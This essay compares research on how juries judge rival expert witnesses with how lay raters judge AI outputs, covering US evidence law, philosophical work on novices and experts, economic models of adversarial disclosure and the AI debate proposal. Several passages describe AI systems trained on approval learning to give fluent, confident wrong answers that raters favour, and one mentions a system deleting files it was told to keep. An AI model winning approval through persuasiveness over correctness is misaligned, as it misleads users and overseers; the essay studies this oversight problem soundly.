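# What jury research on expert witnesses shows about humans rating superhuman AI

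## How courts use expert witnesses, and how human ratings train AI

In a jury trial, ordinary citizens decide the disputed facts of a case. When those facts involve medicine, engineering or statistics, jurors hear from expert witnesses, whom the court allows to give opinions because of their special knowledge. These experts often contradict one another. Legal scholars and psychologists have studied for decades what jurors respond to in such testimony, what they miss and how often they get the case right. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now train and check them partly by asking people to rate their outputs, some of which concern subjects the raters have never studied. Those raters, like jurors hearing expert testimony, are lay evaluators, people who must judge claims in a field without having any training in it.

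The lawsuits over Roundup, a weed killer, are a good example of the juror's task. The plaintiffs say that Roundup gave them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer, and that its maker, Monsanto, failed to warn them. Hans (2025) recounts in *Juries Judging Science* that scientists for the two sides gave juries sharply conflicting evidence on whether Roundup causes the disease. Some juries found for the plaintiff and others for the company. In one trial, the jury concluded that Roundup had more likely than not caused the cancer of the plaintiff, a Mr Hardeman. The presiding judge wrote that both sides of the scientific debate had credible evidence.

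### How a trial with experts runs

The jury decides the facts, and the judge decides the law, including what the jurors may hear. Ordinary witnesses testify to what they know personally, while an expert witness may also offer a professional opinion, often about events the expert never saw.

Usually one of the two sides has found and hired that expert. Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, quotes survey figures that Judge Lewis Kaplan published in 2006. Of the lawyers surveyed, 84% said that how adamantly an expert supported their position was an important consideration in choosing one. Of the experts, 64% believed that a willingness to draw firm conclusions mattered to getting hired. Jurors therefore tend to hear from experts who are willing to sound certain, and whose views may not represent opinion in the field.

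US trials all follow much the same order, which the Judicial Learning Center describes in its student guide *Your Day in Court*. The side that brings the case (the prosecutor in a criminal trial, the plaintiff in a civil one) bears the burden of proof and so goes first. After opening statements, which jurors may not treat as evidence, that side's lawyer calls witnesses and questions each in turn, in what is called direct examination. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the same witness, and the judge may let the first lawyer ask more questions in reply. Once the first side has finished, the defence can call its own witnesses in the same way. An opposing expert therefore normally testifies after the jurors have heard the first expert's whole account. All witnesses swear or affirm to tell the truth, and those who make false claims under oath risk prosecution for perjury.

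After closing arguments, the judge instructs the jurors on the law they must apply, and they deliberate with no time limit. In federal court their verdict must be unanimous. They deliberate in private, and the court keeps no record of what they say. This is one reason researchers rely so heavily on mock jury experiments, in which participants decide a simulated case and the researchers vary one feature of it.

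### Which experts a jury is allowed to hear

Before any of this, the judge may have to rule on admissibility, which is whether the jurors may hear a piece of evidence. US federal courts have changed their approach to experts twice in a century, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes both changes.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Many other courts adopted this test. Judges could apply it with little scientific understanding, because they could in effect count how many scientists in the relevant field accepted a technique. When the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, Rule 702 covered expert testimony but did not mention *Frye*, which led to considerable controversy over whether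 the old test had survived.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test for admitting scientific testimony and told trial judges to examine the reliability of the science themselves. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy, and the trial court had excluded their expert testimony on causation under *Frye*, the general acceptance test. The Supreme Court gave judges five factors to consider, none of them decisive: whether the method has been or could be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how far the relevant scientists accept it. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented on this point, objected that trial judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

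Two further rulings extended the judge's role. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an expert when the gap between the studies and the expert's conclusion is too wide. The experts in that case had relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer from the plaintiff's. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court applied the reliability requirement to all experts, scientific or not. That case concerned an expert who diagnosed tyre failures using his own four-factor test.

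The current version of Rule 702 dates from 1 December 2023. The side that offers an expert must now show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. This standard of proof already applied, but the rulemakers wrote it into the text because many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning for the jury to weigh. They also reworded the last requirement to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. Capra, who was reporter to the rulemaking committee, reproduces its explanation that jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods and may also be unable to tell when the expert's conclusions go beyond what those methods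 support. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, reports that federal appeals courts have begun to follow the amendment and to treat a thin factual basis or a misapplied method as grounds for excluding testimony.

Even a strict judge leaves the jury to decide which expert is right. The National Academies describe a case in which a pharmacologist used a standard formula to estimate how much cocaine a person had taken before a fatal traffic accident. The trial judge excluded him because other pharmacologists used a different technique. The appeals court held that this was a mistake, since the expert needed only to have reached his conclusion by a sound method. Two experts can both meet that standard and still contradict each other, in which case the judge admits both.

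In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge decides the facts as well as the law. Screening out bad evidence is then much less useful, because the judge has to look at the evidence to screen it. According to *Binding Hercules* (2023), an article on bench trials, judges sometimes admit evidence "for what it is worth" even where a careful reading of the rules would exclude it. The law firm Reed Smith (2021), discussing a Delaware case, explains that courts in that state often prefer to hear the expert first and decide afterwards how much weight to give the opinion.

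### How a human rating becomes a training signal

Modern chatbots run on language models, programs that produce text. Developers first train such a model to predict text and then adjust it towards answers that people want. In a common version of the second step, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the language model, in many small steps, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Developers also use ratings to check, for example, whether people prefer a new version of a system to the old one.

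The developers want good answers, but a rating only records that somebody judged an answer to be good, so how closely it tracks quality depends on what the rater can recognize. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model gives one answer that is correct but full of qualifications and another that is wrong but fluent and confident. A rater who knows no pharmacology may well pick the second. That choice goes into the data like any other and makes the model slightly more likely to give fluent, confident answers that are wrong.

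More ratings do not necessarily cure this. As a simplification, write a rating as

r = q + c + e

where q is the real quality of the answer, c is whatever the answer gains from features that merely impress raters, and e is random error that differs from one rater to the next. Averaging over many raters shrinks e towards zero. It does nothing to c, because the raters share that mistake, and a model adjusted to raise r can do so by raising c.

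In OpenAI's 2018 announcement *AI safety via debate*, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving wrote that asking people which behaviour is safe and useful works only if they can recognise good and bad behaviour. A system's behaviour may be too complex for that, they wrote, as with an AI system that works in computer security or one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

An output is superhuman for a rater who could not have produced it and cannot check it without help, so the term depends on the rater as well as the AI. A corporate tax memo may be beyond a student but routine for a tax lawyer, so a developer who doubts the student's rating can ask the lawyer. If the work is beyond every living specialist, the developer has no better-qualified rater to ask.

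### Content, cues and scepticism

Hans draws on cognitive psychology to describe two ways lay evaluators can respond to an expert. They can think slowly and deliberately, working through the evidence, or quickly and intuitively, going by surface features. She argues that a trial's long adversarial presentation, the judge's instructions and the group discussion all encourage slow thinking, but that jurors may fall back on fast thinking when testimony becomes hard to follow. The surface features, which psychologists call peripheral cues, include an expert's credentials, confidence and jargon, and the length of an argument.

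A homeowner with a damp ceiling asks two roofers for an opinion. The first climbs up, photographs a cracked joint beside the chimney and runs water over it until the ceiling drips. The second looks up from the pavement, names a different cause in trade jargon and mentions his thirty years in the business. A homeowner who asks what the water test proves is weighing content, while one who goes by the thirty years and the firm tone is relying on peripheral cues. Experience does make a roofer more likely to be right, but the second roofer would have the same experience and tone even if he were guessing.

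Now a neighbour warns the homeowner, who had trusted both roofers at 8 out of 10, that roofers talk a lot of nonsense. If the homeowner still trusts the roofer with the water test at 8 but lowers the other to 3, the warning has improved the homeowner's sensitivity, which means giving more weight to sound evidence than to unsound evidence. If the homeowner instead lowers both to 4, the warning has produced only general scepticism, and the homeowner is equally less likely to pay for the right repair or the wrong one.

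Jurors' trust in flawed testimony falls whether they notice the flaw or are just sceptical of experts in general. To show that mock jurors noticed the flaw, researchers need to compare their reactions with reactions to a sound version of the testimony. In the paired ratings that train AI systems, general scepticism achieves even less than it does in court, because marking both answers down by the same amount doesn't change which one is ahead.

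### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between jurors and people who judge AI systems goes back at least to that announcement of May 2018, in which OpenAI proposed AI debate. In this procedure, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. OpenAI hoped that a person who could not solve a problem might still see which side had the better argument, "similar to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". Amodei and Irving wrote that people might turn out to be poor judges, because they are not clever enough or because they believe what they want to believe, and they treated this as something to test. Their comparison was about debate, and it fits ordinary rating less well because no opponent cross-examines the AI system. An ordinary rater is closer to a juror who hears only one side's expert before reaching a verdict.

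A later forum post compared AI debate with the law of evidence. Its author pointed out that both leave the final decision on facts to a human, and that many rules of evidence exist because human fact-finders are fallible. Under Rule 403, for instance, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The author suggested training AI debaters to avoid the kinds of argument that courts have learned to distrust, or having a mediator remove such arguments before the human judge sees them. A commenter doubted that the rules had evolved to find the truth rather than to serve the legal system's other purposes. The author replied that truth is the rules' stated aim, but granted exceptions such as lawyer-client confidentiality.

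One possible conclusion from the courtroom record is that lay evaluators fail, because, as Judge Learned Hand objected in 1901, someone who needs an expert cannot judge between two of them. Another is that competition makes up for what lay evaluators don't know, because an opponent who knows the subject will point out flaws that a juror would miss. A third is that the courtroom is a poor guide either way, because a human expert who has been screened by a judge and testifies under oath has too little in common with an AI system trained to win approval.

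## The case that lay people cannot judge between experts

In 1901 Learned Hand, a young lawyer who later became one of the best-known judges in the United States, published an article on expert testimony in the *Harvard Law Review*. His argument starts from how experts differ from other witnesses. If a neighbour testifies that she saw a man climb through a window at dusk, jurors can judge her account from their own experience of neighbours and of seeing things at dusk and from a distance. A chemist who testifies that a poison breaks down in the body within a week is stating a general truth drawn from specialised experience, and the court allows this opinion because the jurors lack that experience.

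Suppose a second chemist then swears that the poison lasts for months. The jurors must decide which of these general truths to apply, and to do so on the merits they would need to know some chemistry. If they knew it, the court would not have needed either witness. In the words Hans quotes, each statement rests on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own", and the expert is necessary only because jurors are "incompetent for such a task". The jury could take one chemist's answer on trust, but it cannot do the same with two answers that contradict each other.

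*The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) argues that a trial is far too short for experts to teach jurors enough science to decide for themselves. Cheng grants that following a scientific dispute takes less training than doing the research, so jurors may not need 10,000 hours of study, but he argues that they need more than 10. He thinks US courts assume something like the opposite, that jurors can learn enough during the trial. Judges in one federal circuit tell jurors to judge expert testimony as they would any other witness's, and the standard instruction in Oklahoma tells them that they need not surrender their own judgment to anyone's education or experience.

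### Judging the expert instead of the claim

Brewer's *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998) argues that jurors who can't assess the science can't solve the problem by assessing the scientists instead. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and who have already heard each other's reasons without changing their minds. A dozen people who are not mathematicians then listen to both groups and vote to settle the matter. Few people would trust the result, and Brewer finds the way courts handle scientific experts disturbingly similar.

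Brewer argues that choosing well between scientists requires an understanding of the aims and methods of science, which most jurors and judges lack. They therefore go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Such a choice is "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that the person making it has no adequate reason to think it correct. A verdict that depends on it is often arbitrary too, and Brewer concludes that such a verdict lacks legal justification. It violates what he calls intellectual due process, the principle that courts owe the people before them a reasoned decision as well as a fair procedure. His argument applies to judges as much as juries, so a bench trial would not solve the problem.

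Credentials can be an arbitrary basis for choosing between experts in court, because each side picks its own expert and a lawyer with a weak case can often still find a professor. A professor of toxicology is more likely to be right about poisons than a passer-by, but when both experts are professors at good universities, their credentials don't show which one is right. Demeanour is a worse guide, because lawyers can pay for it directly. Brewer warns that it is especially poor where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is in adversarial courts today and was in ancient Greece in the time of the sophists, who were paid to teach rhetoric. Saks (2023) calls falling back on an expert's credibility "more of an illusion than a solution".

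Brewer's argument combines a claim about what jurors would need to know to judge between experts with a claim about what they do without that knowledge. Experiments on credentials can test only the second claim. Even if they showed that jurors listen closely to what experts say, Brewer could still reply that jurors have no sound way to assess it.

### Deferring to the experts

People who accept this argument have mostly wanted to leave the technical question to experts. Hand proposed that a board of experts, or a single expert, that neither side had called should advise the jury on the general truths that bear on the case. The jury would still decide what had happened and apply those truths to it. In the poison example, the board would say how long the poison lasts in the body, and the jury would decide whether the defendant had bought any.

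The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a similar division of labour for public policy in 1967, in what became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a technical dispute would present their cases and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from other fields, instead of a lay jury. The panel would publish its findings of fact and leave politicians to decide what to do about them. A federal task force recommended testing the idea in 1976, but the US government never set up such a court.

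Under Cheng's consensus rule, jurors in a Roundup trial would decide whether the relevant scientists believe that glyphosate, the weed killer's active ingredient, causes non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, rather than decide for themselves whether it does. This goes further than the general acceptance test in *Frye*, which governed only admissibility, because what scientists accept would settle the scientific issue in the verdict. Cheng points out that jurors already defer this way in medical malpractice cases, where the profession's own practice sets the standard of care. He expects critics to say that the rule is too conservative towards new theories and that a court which defers has given up its job. He answers that deferring to people who know more is sensible and unavoidable.

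The harder problem is how a lay person finds out what the experts believe. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, separates Cheng's change of question from his claim that lay people can answer the new question reliably, and disputes that claim. He would have judges use consensus reasoning in a revised admissibility hearing to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves. *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) also assigns the task to judges, although it calls Cheng's proposal one of the most constructive criticisms of the *Daubert* regime.

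In some fields, scientific academies have published an agreed position that a juror can read. But if the case concerns a new chemical with only a dozen studies, each side could hire an expert to testify about what other experts think, and the jury would again face two contradictory witnesses.

### Screening out what misleads

Another remedy leaves the decision with lay people but controls what reaches them. Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence that misleads jurors, confuses the issues or needlessly repeats what they have already heard. The proposal to apply such rules to AI debate, through the debaters' training or a mediator, rests on the same reasoning.

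How well this works depends on what the mediator knows. Anyone can recognise an appeal to pity, an irrelevant attack on the opponent or a repeated point, but a false premise about protein folding looks like a true one to a mediator who has never studied proteins. Cheng makes the same complaint about *Daubert*, which requires trial judges to screen the science although they usually know no more of it than the jurors do. Screening by form can therefore remove some of the peripheral cues that make a bad argument persuasive, while leaving the errors that only a specialist would notice. Developers could use an AI system as the mediator, but then someone has to judge whether its rulings are right.

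### The argument applied to AI

For people who rate AI outputs, the sceptical case runs as follows.

1. A rater can judge an output on its merits only as far as the rater can check what it claims.
2. As the gap in knowledge between the system and the rater grows, the rater can check less of what makes the output right or wrong.
3. Where raters cannot check an output, they go by how convincing it is.
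4. Training on approval makes outputs more convincing, whether or not it makes them more correct.
5. Therefore, as the gap grows, approval carries less information about truth and more about persuasive skill.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's answers are correct, and a rater approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. An approved answer then has a 75% chance of being correct. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the rater approves 80% of them, that chance falls to about 53%, barely above the 50% chance for an answer nobody has rated. Meanwhile the approval rate rises from 60% to 85%, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the system had improved.

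It is also harder for raters of superhuman AI to defer to experts than it is for jurors. Hand could have the jury defer to a board of chemists, and Cheng could have it defer to the published views of toxicologists. When an output is beyond every living specialist, no human experts can fill that role, and the only sources with more expertise than the rater are other AI systems.

The second premise has exceptions, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. No living mathematician may be able to find two large primes whose product is a given 300-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply the two together to check the answer. In such cases, the rater's approval is no less reliable when the system knows far more than the rater. The third premise leaves out everything a rater might learn about the source of an answer rather than its content, and the best-known reply to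 Hand's argument starts from that omission.

### What a novice can find out about an expert

In *Experts*, a philosophy paper, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who faces two rival experts and has no opinion on the subject that he is willing to rely on. Goldman agrees that much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true, but argues that the novice may still have good grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two by qualified people (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

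Experts' arguments can help even a novice who cannot follow the evidence in them. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts none, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this sign is fallible, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing the same opinion from a hundred followers tells the novice nothing that the guru had not already told him. The general point follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose the novice has already taken into account that expert X believes it. When he learns that expert Y believes it too, he should multiply his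 odds on H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence for X's view only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong, for instance because Y ran a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group that takes its opinions from one leader.

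Bias is often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In court this helps only when one expert has more reason to be biased than the other, and usually both are being paid.

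Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer's predictions repeatedly come true has good reason to believe the next one, without learning any astronomy. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs work. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were thousands of possible answers. An expert whom novices have verified in this way can also vouch for others, such as the students he trained. Goldman admits that jurors cannot research the witnesses' records, and he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

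Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that novices cannot use Goldman's list to settle a real dispute, because applying it takes the expertise they lack. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who have not also trained as debaters. Novices also struggle to judge whether experts reached their views independently. People who reject mainstream climate science attribute its consensus to groupthink, and to check this, an outsider must know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. All scientists rely on colleagues to some degree, and the proper amount varies by speciality. Levy concludes that the list helps people who already trust good sources to extend that trust to new ones, but does little for those who are at a loss or already trust the wrong people.

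This is a strong objection to relying on argument and agreement. It is weaker against track records such as eclipse predictions, where the novice can check the result himself without already trusting anyone.

### When a fair verdict doesn't need the science

Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, questions whether jurors need as much knowledge as Hand supposed. Hans recounts a trade-secrets case Lempert described, in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. With one exception, he still found their preferred verdicts "eminently sensible", because a fair result did not depend on understanding the evidence as a scientist would. A trade-secrets case can depend on whether a company kept its process confidential and whether a former employee took it to a competitor, and jurors can decide both without understanding the process. Hans concludes more generally that jurors need to understand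 expert testimony only well enough to apply it to the facts.

Lempert's example is one case, and he himself judged the verdicts sensible. His point still limits Hand's argument, which concerns only disputes where the experts' disagreement decides the outcome. The Roundup trials come much closer to that, since a plaintiff whose cancer had another cause should lose however badly Monsanto behaved. Ratings of AI outputs also vary in how much they depend on a technical issue. A rater who knows no programming can see that a system deleted files it had been told to leave alone, but judging whether a new proof or a drug design is correct depends entirely on the technical issue.

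### Goldman's evidence for a superhuman output

A language model will explain and defend a superhuman answer for as long as a rater asks. In ordinary rating, no opponent tries to rebut its arguments, so the rater cannot make the comparison that Goldman relies on. AI debate would make that comparison possible, but the rater could learn little from the debaters' fluency, because developers would have trained both of them to win.

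Agreement among AI systems is also easy to get, and Goldman's formula shows when it adds evidence. A developer can put the same question to a thousand copies of one model, but where the copies share a mistake, their agreement on it counts for no more than one copy's answer. Systems from different companies are more independent, but it is hard to say how much more if they learned from much the same text and from raters with the same blind spots.

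Nobody is qualified to assess a superhuman output directly, which removes the most useful form of Goldman's third kind of evidence. Tests with known answers can serve as credentials, but they show competence only at levels where somebody could mark the answers. As evidence of bias, the rater already knows that training rewarded the system for winning approval. That is a reason to discount the system's confidence in general, but it does not help the rater tell a correct answer from a wrong one, because the same training produced both.

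Raters could be better placed than jurors to use track records. A developer can put thousands of questions to a system and wait to see whether the program runs, the forecast comes true or the new material conducts electricity at the stated temperature. No court could do this with an expert witness in the middle of a trial. The method works only for claims that a non-specialist can eventually check, and some of those checks come too late to be useful, as with a prediction about a drug's effects over thirty years. Developers also keep changing their systems, so one version's record may not hold for the next. And a system that is reliable on questions whose answers people can check may be less reliable on other questions, particularly if its training rewarded accuracy on the checkable ones and persuasiveness on the rest.

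## The case that competition between experts brings out the truth

Hand's argument assumes that jurors must choose between two disagreeing chemists without help. At a real trial, lawyers question both chemists in front of the jury, and each lawyer can ask her own expert where the other side's testimony is weakest. The rival view is that jurors need far less knowledge than Hand supposed, because people who have that knowledge are paid to find the errors and point them out.

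John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Political considerations aside, he ranked it above trial by jury as the lasting contribution of Anglo-American law to trial procedure. He admitted that a skilful lawyer could use it to make the truth look false, but he thought proper control could remedy this abuse. The law professor Jules Epstein writes that judges at all levels still treat cross-examination as both necessary and sufficient for confronting many kinds of evidence.

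Lawyers tell many stories about the triumphs of cross-examination. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Cross examination of difficult witnesses*, a judge retells one in which a lawyer saw a witness's lips moving along with the questions and worked out that the man was deaf. The judge wonders whether such stories are entirely true, and adds that the triumphs usually depended on a blatant perjurer and a lucky trap. The stories are therefore weak evidence about experts, who can be wrong without lying. To expose an expert's honest mistake, a lawyer has to find it and explain it so that the jury can follow.

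Jury scholars such as Vidmar and Diamond (2001), in *Juries and Expert Evidence*, have defended lay fact-finding. Boudreau (2007) also defends it in *Jurors are competent cue-takers*, though she accepts that scientific evidence easily confuses jurors and that slick framing sways them. She argues that penalties for lying and the threat of verification can substitute for sophistication, and that reformers should look for more such substitutes instead of turning to bench trials or specially qualified juries.

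Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, argues more modestly that the adversarial system may be no worse than the feasible alternatives, including the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, in which judges take the lead in gathering evidence. He calls the adversarial system "radically imperfect" by a Utopian standard, and considers it neither cheap nor highly accurate.

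### How a naive juror can end up fully informed

Economists have worked out conditions under which competition brings out the truth, as Wigmore hoped. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who try to influence a decision-maker with verifiable information, which they can hide but not forge.

Suppose a bakery's oven explodes and the bakery sues the oven's maker. A juror who heard no evidence would award £50,000. Both sides know all four facts that affect the right amount.

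| Fact | Effect on the award | Who gains by showing it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety valve was faulty when the oven left the factory | +£20,000 | Bakery |
| The maker's own engineer had warned about the valve | +£10,000 | Bakery |
| The bakery skipped two services | −£15,000 | Maker |
| The bakery's staff had blocked a vent | −£25,000 | Maker |

The juror is naive, meaning that she adjusts her figure for every fact she sees but doesn't consider what she hasn't seen. If only the bakery presents evidence, it shows the two facts that help it and she awards £80,000. If only the maker does, it shows the other two and she awards £10,000. When both do, she sees all four facts and awards £40,000, the figure a fully informed juror would choose.

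The reasoning doesn't depend on each side having its own set of helpful facts. If the award is above £40,000, the maker can lower it by revealing everything, and if it is below, the bakery can raise it the same way. £40,000 is the only award at which neither side gains by revealing more. The juror reaches that figure without knowing what to ask for or suspecting that anyone is hiding anything.

A more sophisticated juror might not need the second party. If she knows that every oven maker keeps a record of its valve tests, and this maker doesn't produce one, she can assume that the valve failed. The maker then has a reason to show any record better than a failed test. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the issues and the parties' preferences. A lay evaluator often doesn't know which records exist.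 They find that competition generally isn't sufficient for such a person, but it can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reach a similar result for statistical evidence. In their model of a civil lawsuit, each side pays to produce evidence and shows the jury only some of it. The jury starts out biased and wrongly treats what it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

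When both sides present evidence selectively, the distortions can cancel out. Suppose 70% of all possible tests favour the plaintiff, and each side runs 100 tests but shows only the ones that favour it. The plaintiff shows about 70 results and the defendant about 30, so a jury that treats these as a random sample concludes, correctly, that 70% of tests favour the plaintiff. Froeb and Kobayashi suggest that critics may therefore overstate the problem of juries being biased or using simple rules of thumb.

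### What these results assume

Opponents in court have opposed interests less often than it appears. Suppose the oven maker and the valve supplier blame each other for the explosion, and both know that the same valve has caused explosions in other bakeries. Each wants the other to pay, but evidence of the earlier explosions would raise the total damages, so neither mentions them. The naive juror never learns of them, even if the two companies dispute everything else.

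The statements must also be checkable. A juror can inspect a service log, but she can't check an expert's opinion that the valve "probably" caused the explosion in the same way. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) explain that many economists and political scientists think false statements of this kind have no consequences for the speaker, so competition can't ensure that anyone tells the truth. But competition did improve decisions in Boudreau and McCubbins's own laboratory experiments.

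Evidence may be useful even if it can be forged, as long as forging it is expensive. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a legal system in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how a party has behaved. For example, a company that serviced its ovens can hand over its logs cheaply, while one that didn't must pay to fake them. But the model is about deterring bad conduct, and finding the truth has no direct role in it.

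Each side also needs access to the facts that would help it. If only the maker knows about the engineer's warning, the award falls to £30,000 and the bakery can't correct it. Unequal budgets can also mislead the jury. If the plaintiff in the earlier example can afford 200 tests and the defendant only 50, the jury sees about 140 results favouring the plaintiff and 15 favouring the defendant, and its estimate rises from 70% to 90%.

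Posner gives a formula for how much evidence is worth gathering. If x pieces of evidence lead to the right decision with probability x/(x + 1), each piece costs c and the amount at stake is S, the best number to gather is √(S/c) − 1. This number is what would be efficient for society, but a litigant might reason similarly. With £100,000 at stake, a side that pays £1,000 for each piece would gather nine, and a side that pays £4,000 would gather four. If each piece cost more than the amount at stake, a side would gather none, and Froeb and Kobayashi's result would no longer apply.

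Hand's objection concerns the assumption that the juror in the oven case knew how much each fact was worth once she saw it. Competition gets the evidence to her, but she still has to understand it. If the maker's best evidence is a statistical reanalysis of the valve tests, she may not see why it should reduce the award by £25,000, even after the maker presents it.

### Debate as a game between AI systems

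AI debate is meant to reduce how much the judge has to understand. Irving and Amodei set out the full OpenAI proposal with Paul Christiano in 2018. Each debater answers the question, the two take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. The developers would train a system by having it debate copies of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. This also keeps the two sides equally capable. Unlike opposing lawyers, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

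In the paper's example, two debaters advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters continue along this single line of argument, each choosing the reply most damaging to the other, until one has no good answer. The judge therefore doesn't hear every argument about beaches, prices and weather. But if both debaters argue well, the outcome of this line is evidence of how all the others would have ended.

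The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep a false story consistent while an honest opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. OpenAI illustrated this with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below that spot. Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge. In the researchers' informal games, the honest player usually won. In a small test with a computer program as the judge, debate raised accuracy in recognising handwritten digits from 59.4% to 88.9%.

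It may not be possible to settle complex moral or scientific questions by checking a single pixel, and a judge may hold firm views about them. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rely on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. The paper suggests taking a majority vote of several judges, training judges, or using debate only for questions that people judge well. It leaves open whether these measures would be enough.

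### What an ideal judge could decide

The paper's main theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The argument replaces the human judge with a program, H, that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. It can handle harder problems, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, if an AI system proposes an answer and H only has to check it.

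A debate of two statements goes further. Alice wins if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question, x is her statement, y is Bob's reply and 1 means that H sides with her. She needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Further rounds extend the pattern, and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets H decide every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

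Counting prime numbers shows why the judge has so little to do. There are 78,498 primes below a million, of which 41,538 are below 500,000. Suppose Alice claims a total of 78,500 and gives the correct figure for the lower half. The upper half would have to contain 36,962 primes, two more than it does. Bob says the upper half is wrong, so Alice must split it and give a count for each part. At every split, at least one of her counts must be false, and Bob picks a false one. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only simple arithmetic and this one test to catch a false total, so Alice does best to give the true one at the start.

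Something similar might answer Hand's objection. The OpenAI researchers imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice names the line she says contains the first mistake, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute until they disagree about only one small inference. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what every word means.

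The theorem, however, assumes that H has no prejudices and never loses track of the argument, and that both debaters play perfectly. The researchers call the result only an analogy. They also doubt that every sound judgment can be narrowed down in this way. A doctor may diagnose an illness from ten weak signs, and a debate about one of them could miss how they fit together.

### When nobody can find the flaw

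Bob could win the prime-counting game because he knew which count was wrong. Suppose instead that he has concluded by another method that Alice's total is false, but he can't count either half. He has to guess at each split, and if he picks a half that Alice has counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If only one half is wrong each time, his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

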